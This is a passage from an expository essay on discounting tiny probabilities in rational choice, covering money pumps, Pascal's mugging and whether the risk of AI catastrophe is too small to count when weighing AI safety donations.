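The agent reasons backwards from the later offer. Once E has occurred, the chance of losing the million is one half, which no discounter ignores, so the agent would cancel the toss. Declining the first offer therefore amounts to a 0.98 chance of $1 and otherwise nothing, worth 98 cents. The original gamble has a 0.99 chance of $1 and a 0.01 chance of losing the million. The agent ignores the loss and values the gamble at 99 cents, or about 98.5 cents after the fee, and so pays the fee. Whatever happens, the agent ends up half a cent worse off than if they had declined both offers. Tail discounting with a threshold of 0.01 leads to the same choice.

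The agent has paid a trivial fee to lose the option of cancelling a coin toss that could cost a million dollars. An expected value maximiser would pay nearly $10,000 to keep that option. Unlike in the Continuity money pump, the agent gets nothing in return for the fee.

Kosonen notes that judging similar choices together does not help here. Grouping works by adding up risks the agent has ignored one at a time, but this pump has only one risk of losing the million. An agent who considers both choices together can see that the best plan by their own standards is to decline both offers, but also that they will not follow it if E occurs.

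### Keeping to a plan and other ways out

An agent could stop looking ahead and take whatever seems best at each point. This defeats the exploiter above, because the agent believes they are keeping the gamble and so declines the first offer. But Kosonen shows that such an agent can be exploited by a reversed version of the pump, in which they pay to swap one gamble for another and then, if E occurs, pay again to swap back.

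Short-sighted discounters can also end up pursuing prizes whose overall probability is far below their threshold. Kosonen describes a series of gambles for an agent with a threshold just below 0.01. The first offers a 0.01 chance of $10 and otherwise costs a cent. A winner can then go on to a 0.01 chance of $10,000, and a winner of that to a 0.01 chance of $10 million. The agent accepts at every stage, and so takes an overall one in a million chance of the $10 million.

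A more promising policy is resolute choice, which means adopting a plan and keeping to it unless something unexpected happens. A resolute agent declines both offers and pays no fee. If E occurs, however, they must go through with the coin toss, with an even chance of losing a million dollars to win one, when they could have walked away. The loss can be as large as one likes, and Kosonen points out that its probability once E has occurred can be almost 1. She concludes that no reasonable view recommends this. Supporters of resolute choice expect a good plan to include some steps that would be foolish on their own, but this step seems too foolish to defend that way.

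Kosonen also argues that discounters who reject resolute choice would still commit themselves to the coin toss in advance if they could. This argument has less force against discounters, because committing in advance means accepting a 1% chance of losing a million in return for a slightly better chance of a dollar, and a discounter with a 2% threshold already accepts that ignoring such a loss is rational. Kosonen acknowledges in a note that the argument may beg the question. The case against resolute choice does not depend on this argument, because once E has occurred the agent has no small probability left to ignore.

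Other policies require the agent to avoid bad plans without committing them to a good one. One rule forbids paying for a plan that the agent could keep for free. It blocks the original pump, but in a version with three options the agent pays two fees for a gamble they could have had for one. Another rule blocks that version by forbidding every plan that costs more than an otherwise identical one. The exploiter can get around this rule by selling a gamble with slightly different probabilities, so that the two plans differ in more than cost. Kosonen also finds it arbitrary to forbid these plans while allowing others that the agent likes even less.

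The discounter might object that someone with these preferences could not really have declined both offers. Kosonen replies that the preferences themselves are the problem, since an agent with different ones would have kept the gamble for free. This seems right, though the money pump does not show that unlimited expected value is correct. Kosonen acknowledges that agents who put no upper limit on value are open to other money pumps whether or not they discount, because they violate versions of Independence that cover infinitely many prospects.

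### Cibinel's dilemma

Nicholas Smith's view allows the threshold to vary between decisions. Cibinel argues in *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting* (2023) that this flexibility does not help. The argument starts from lotteries like Pruss's random-number game, in which every outcome is improbable but the agent should not ignore them all. A discounter needs a precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to ignore. Cibinel contends that any such procedure will either give verdicts as reckless as those of expected value theory or produce cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

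Tail discounting avoids cycles by evaluating each prospect on its own, but it can be reckless. Kosonen observes that it implies Pascal should pay the mugger if he already has a non-negligible chance of something at least as good as the mugger's prize. Suppose Pascal uses Buffon's threshold and has a 2 in 10,000 chance of 10²⁰ happy days from some other source. The mugger's 10¹⁸ days are no longer among the best outcomes that Pascal trims, so his one in ten quadrillion chance of getting them counts in full and adds about a hundred days to the value of paying.

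A discounter could prevent this by looking only at the difference between two options and ignoring any difference that is too improbable. Paying the mugger would then make only a negligible difference, whatever else Pascal might receive. But this rule leads to a cycle in the dollar game. Playing one round is better than playing none, because the extra risk is negligible and the agent gains a dollar. Two rounds are better than one, and three are better than two, for the same reason. Yet playing none is better than playing three, because the difference in risk is now about 1.5 in 10,000, which is too large to ignore. An agent committed to three rounds would pay $1,000 to get out, then sign up again one round at a time, and be ready to pay another $1,000.

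Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with context leaves the agent either vulnerable to cycles or willing to pay for tiny chances of huge prizes. In the dollar game, the agent could break the cycle by lowering the threshold below 1 in 20,000. But the stranger could then offer a tenth of a cent for a 1 in 20 million risk, which is still a terrible deal, and build a longer cycle from these smaller steps. If the threshold keeps falling in response, the agent will eventually count chances as small as the mugger's, and will pay for them if the prize is large enough. If it stops falling, even smaller steps will produce another cycle.

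Cibinel concludes that, unless someone finds a general framework that justifies discounting, philosophers must either accept the unwelcome implications of recklessness or doubt whether a theory of rational choice is possible. A third option is to put an upper limit on value, but discounters hope to avoid that.

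## What the dispute means for Pascal's mugging and AI risk

Discounting lets Pascal refuse the mugger in the original story. He puts the chance of payment at one in ten quadrillion, which is below Buffon's, Condorcet's and Monton's thresholds, so he ignores the promised days and keeps his ten livres. The mugger gains nothing by promising more, because a larger prize does not make payment more likely.

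The mugger does better by making himself slightly more believable. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is only five times the probability that Pascal starts with. If a good conjuring trick raised Pascal's estimate to just above that threshold, the value of the offer under naive discounting would go from nothing to about 500 happy days, and the mugger could then increase it without limit by promising more. Pascal can't rule out such a rise in his estimate in advance. As Kosonen notes, if the mugger took him to the magical dimension he claims to come from, Pascal should find the promise more probable.

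A higher threshold gives more protection against muggers. Buffon's threshold is a trillion times Pascal's starting estimate. It also handles a case from Martin Smith, in which a mugger demands a wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that would kill billions. If the chance that the mugger is telling the truth is one in a billion, a discounter with Buffon's threshold keeps the wallet, while one with Monton's threshold hands it over. But a higher threshold also excludes more of the risks that people think they should take seriously.

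Like tail discounting, stochastic discounting has trouble with agents who already have a real chance of something as good as the mugger's prize, if it counts final totals instead of changes from the present. In Kosonen's example, someone who thinks there is a real chance of going to Heaven cannot ignore any promise, however large. Counting changes from the present lets the agent refuse the mugger, but the agent must then sometimes prefer one prospect to another that has at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some.

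### Other grounds for refusing

A more natural reason to refuse the mugger is that nobody has evidence precise enough to support a figure like one in ten quadrillion. Hayley Clatterbuck, of the Worldview Investigation Team (WIT) at the research group Rethink Priorities, defends discounting on this basis. A roulette player at a well-regulated casino knows that the chance of a 12 is 1 in 38, whereas the probability that a mugger will pay expresses our uncertainty about what the world is like. Clatterbuck compares our evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which can show that a board is between 10 and 11 cm wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6.

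Such fine differences can decide which option maximises expected value. Suppose a mugger asks for a wallet containing $1 and promises $1 billion in return, and we think there is a one in a billion chance that he will pay. A second mugger might later offer $2 billion to anyone who still has their wallet. Whether to pay the first mugger then depends on whether the chance of getting the $2 billion is above or below 1 in 2 billion. Clatterbuck argues that we may treat such probabilities as zero when we cannot distinguish them from zero on our evidence.

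This gives the threshold a basis in evidence, and the principles of rational choice need not change when a probability crosses it, although we lose the ability to apply them. But there is still a cut-off. Clatterbuck asks whether someone who is 75% confident that the second mugger's chance exceeds 1 in 2 billion is uncertain enough to round down, and accepts that some arbitrariness remains. A slight improvement in the evidence could still make the agent count an outcome they had been ignoring, and the value of the gamble would jump. Like Nicholas Smith's appeal to imprecision, this defence is weak when applied to the St Petersburg game.

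High stakes create a further difficulty. Suppose our evidence shows only that a missile's chance of stopping a deadly asteroid is somewhere between zero and 1 in 900 million. Clatterbuck answers that we should act on a higher figure, because wrongly doing nothing would be much worse than wasting a missile. The mugger could use the same reasoning to ask for ten livres. Clatterbuck can reply that the asteroid case involves only one long shot, whereas the mugger's promise has many rivals, such as the second mugger's, so Pascal could lose as much by paying as by refusing. This is a good reply, but it works only if there are rival long shots.

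Martin Smith decides which outcomes to ignore by how much special explanation they would need. A death on a short drive to the shops would need one, such as the brakes failing. Drawing the one marked ticket from a barrel of a billion would not, since the person had to draw some ticket. He ranks outcomes by their abnormality in whole-number steps. An agent may ignore outcomes above a chosen rank and weighs the rest by their probabilities. If a man threatens a nuclear strike unless the agent hands over a wallet, the agent may keep it, because it would be highly abnormal for him to launch one. But if drawing the marked ticket means an innocent person's death, the agent may not ignore that chance, however many tickets there are.

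Under this test, a small change in probability cannot by itself make an outcome negligible. There is still a jump at the cut-off rank, where an outcome loses all its weight for being one step more abnormal than another. The test also doesn't help when the small probabilities come from a fair random process. A long run of tails needs no more explanation than any other sequence, so the test doesn't discount it, and an agent who sets no upper limit on value would still pay any finite fee to play the St Petersburg game.

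Martin Smith acknowledges another problem, which he leaves open. If a roof stays up only when all 20 of its supports hold, and each has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has about a one in three chance of collapsing. Yet the collapse is no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, so if a single failure is abnormal enough to ignore, the agent may ignore the collapse too.

Pascal could instead count every probability but allow for his own errors in estimating them. In a dialogue in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to decide today how he will respond to tomorrow's muggers. Suppose the evidence gives half of them a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other half a 10⁻²⁰ chance, but Pascal cannot tell which are which. Whatever he guesses, he should plan on the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Suppose also that he values his wallet at one day.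 If a mugger promises 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days and Pascal guesses 10⁻¹⁶, the offer will seem worth 1.5 days. By his present estimate it is worth only about 0.75 days, so he should plan to refuse.

Russell also considers a model in which Pascal's guesses are informative but often wrong by several orders of magnitude. In one example, Pascal should divide a guess of 10⁻¹² by 225, so he should turn down an offer that seems worth a hundred times its cost. The correction changes smoothly with the guess, which avoids a jump. But the correction is always finite, so he should still accept an offer that seems worth a thousand times its cost. Very low guesses are likely to be too low, and he should therefore multiply a guess of 10⁻²⁰ by about 1,500. As a result, he refuses muggers who look unusually honest but pays those who look unusually dishonest.

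### Is an AI catastrophe too unlikely to count?

Russell's characters then imagine benefactors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project to build machines that might help far more people. Nobody is trying to cheat these benefactors. They are estimating how much good they could do, and their answer may depend on a tiny probability.

The same issue arises for longtermism, the view that the expected value of our most important decisions depends mainly on their effects in the far future. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) considers three ways discounting might undermine this view and argues that none succeeds. One, the low risks argument, is that existential catastrophes, which would destroy humanity's long-term potential, are too improbable to count.

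Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are rough, but they are far above the proposed thresholds. Axios points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI will kill off humanity. People who estimate the probability of "doom" also do not all mean the same thing by it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of AI researchers reports median answers of 5% or 10% to three questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes.

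More recent forecasts concern smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasters' estimates of the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. These estimates don't show how likely the forecasters think extinction is.

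Kosonen's calculations use a deliberately low estimate from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the next century. Even this is ten times Buffon's threshold. A naive discounter could still ignore the risk by dividing it into risks small enough to fall below the threshold, such as extinction between one and two o'clock on a certain day. Kosonen rightly regards this as absurd.

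Under tail discounting, extinction may count even if it is extremely improbable, because the agent ignores only the best and worst outcomes. Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance that the future will be better than extinction, and a non-negligible chance that it will be worse because suffering outweighs the good in it. If so, extinction is between the ignored extremes, and the agent counts even a tiny reduction in its probability.

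### How large a future does the case need?

According to the small future argument, longtermism depends on unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds, and discounters should ignore these. Kosonen tests this by comparing two uses of $10,000. Giving it to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 2.5 lives. She assumes that spending $1 billion on AI safety would remove at least 1% of the 1 in 1,000 risk, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000. If the effect is proportional to spending, $10,000 reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion. AI safety therefore saves more lives in expectation if survival would mean more than 25 billion future people.

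Humanity could reach that number without leaving Earth. If the population stayed at 11 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 12 trillion people would be born over the next 87,000 years, and the $10,000 would save about 1,200 lives in expectation. Kosonen calculates that AI safety needs an expected human future of only 265 years, compared with about 900,000 years for pandemic prevention and 600 million for asteroid detection. The small future argument therefore fails against AI safety if her cost figures are roughly right, but it is stronger against the other two causes.

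### The chance of making a difference

In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls the no difference argument the strongest of the three. Someone deciding whether to donate $10,000 faces three possibilities: AI will cause a catastrophe either way, it will cause none either way, or it will cause one unless they donate. The third has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion. A donor who ignores it will see no benefit in donating, however likely a catastrophe is.

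This argument depends on a rule that compares each option with doing nothing and ignores improbable differences. If Pascal already has a real chance of Heaven, he needs a similar rule to refuse the mugger. A discounter who wants to be sure of refusing therefore has some reason to ignore the donation too.

Kosonen objects that such rules can favour an option that is never better and sometimes worse. She imagines two space programmes that could extend humanity's future beyond its remaining billion years on Earth, and an agent whose threshold is just above 2%. The first programme gives a 3% chance of two billion years and a 2% chance of five billion. The second gives two billion years in half of the cases where the first gives five billion, and is otherwise the same, so its chances are 4% and 1%. The agent ignores the chance of five billion years under both programmes, and prefers the second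 because it has a higher chance of two billion.

Her other answer is a dilemma for discounters. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and a billion people can each fire a missile with an independent one in a billion chance of stopping it. Together they have about a 63% chance of success. But if they each consider only their own missile and discount using any of the thresholds except Monton's, none of them will make even a small sacrifice to fire it, and the asteroid will hit. Discounters can avoid this by considering everyone's efforts together, much as they group one person's repeated risks. But AI safety donors can do the same, and Kosonen thinks that together they have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe. If discounters refuse to consider other people's efforts, the asteroid case counts heavily against their view.

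Considering people's choices together does not help the mugger. He either has magical powers or he doesn't, so more people paying him doesn't make it more likely that anyone gets the prize. This approach does raise the question of whose choices to include. Kosonen suggests including people whose choices are so similar to ours that our own choice is evidence of theirs, or people working towards a shared goal. Either way, what one donor should do may depend on how many distant strangers face the same choice.

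### What the AI safety figures show

Kosonen's figure of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion is above Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 but below Buffon's. The table also shows results for a $4,000 donation, and for replacing the 1 in 1,000 risk with a 5% risk, in line with the lower survey median. It assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk and that smaller sums reduce it proportionally.

| Spending | Assumed risk | Reduction in risk | Buffon | Condorcet | Monton |
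|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4 in 100 billion | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $4,000 | 5% | 1 in 500 million | Ignored | Ignored | Counts |
| $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Ignored | Counts | Counts |
| $1 billion | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Under Monton's threshold, even five cents of spending would count. Under Condorcet's, with a risk of 1 in 1,000, spending starts to count at about $691 million. If 12 trillion future lives are at stake, a naive discounter who compares the programme with doing nothing values it at zero just below that sum and at about 83 million lives just above it, although the last dollar makes almost no difference to anyone's chance of survival. The verdict on AI safety therefore depends heavily on the choice of threshold, and on whether we consider one donor, one foundation or the whole field.

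*In Defense of Timidity* argues that an individual may decline such long shots and help people alive today instead, but that a rich society can contribute enough to pass any reasonable probability threshold. In the paper's example, a $4,000 donation to prevent pandemics has a 1 in 125 trillion chance of averting extinction. On Kosonen's figures, the same donation to AI safety has 5,000 times that chance, or 1 in 25 billion. This is above the paper's illustrative threshold of one in a trillion, so an individual may decline to donate to AI safety only if the threshold is set higher.

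The author also treats the threshold as a range, in this example from one in a billion to one in a quadrillion. Within the range, the agent may lower the threshold for an option whose expected value is far greater than the alternative's. Longtermists say their donations have this much greater expected value, so the adjustment could bring back the long shots that the author wants individuals to be free to decline. The author still accepts threshold timidity below the range, where any chance of saving humanity is worse than a chance of saving one life that is large enough to count.

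It makes some sense to treat societies differently, because a government that spends $1 billion makes a single decision with a larger probability. But 250,000 people giving $4,000 each would spend the same amount, and on this view each may decline. Citizens who ignore tiny chances of making a difference may also see little reason to vote for a government that would spend the money. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream longtermist projects without also undermining the case for voting, wearing seatbelts or building safer nuclear reactors. He also thinks it would be naive to insist on prioritizing extinction even if the chance of preventing it were one in a quadrillion.

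We can doubt the AI safety figures for reasons unrelated to how small they are. The 1 in 100,000 figure is a cautious guess about the risk multiplied by a guess about what $1 billion would achieve. Russell suggests that people tend to overestimate very small probabilities and should often scale down the expected values they calculate from them. Clatterbuck urges caution when a project's high expected value comes from a probability that reflects ignorance, and warns against counting the chance that a project averts an AI catastrophe while ignoring the chance that it hastens one. If $1 billion were as likely to raise the risk by 1% as to lower it by 1%, the expected reduction would be zero, whatever threshold we used.
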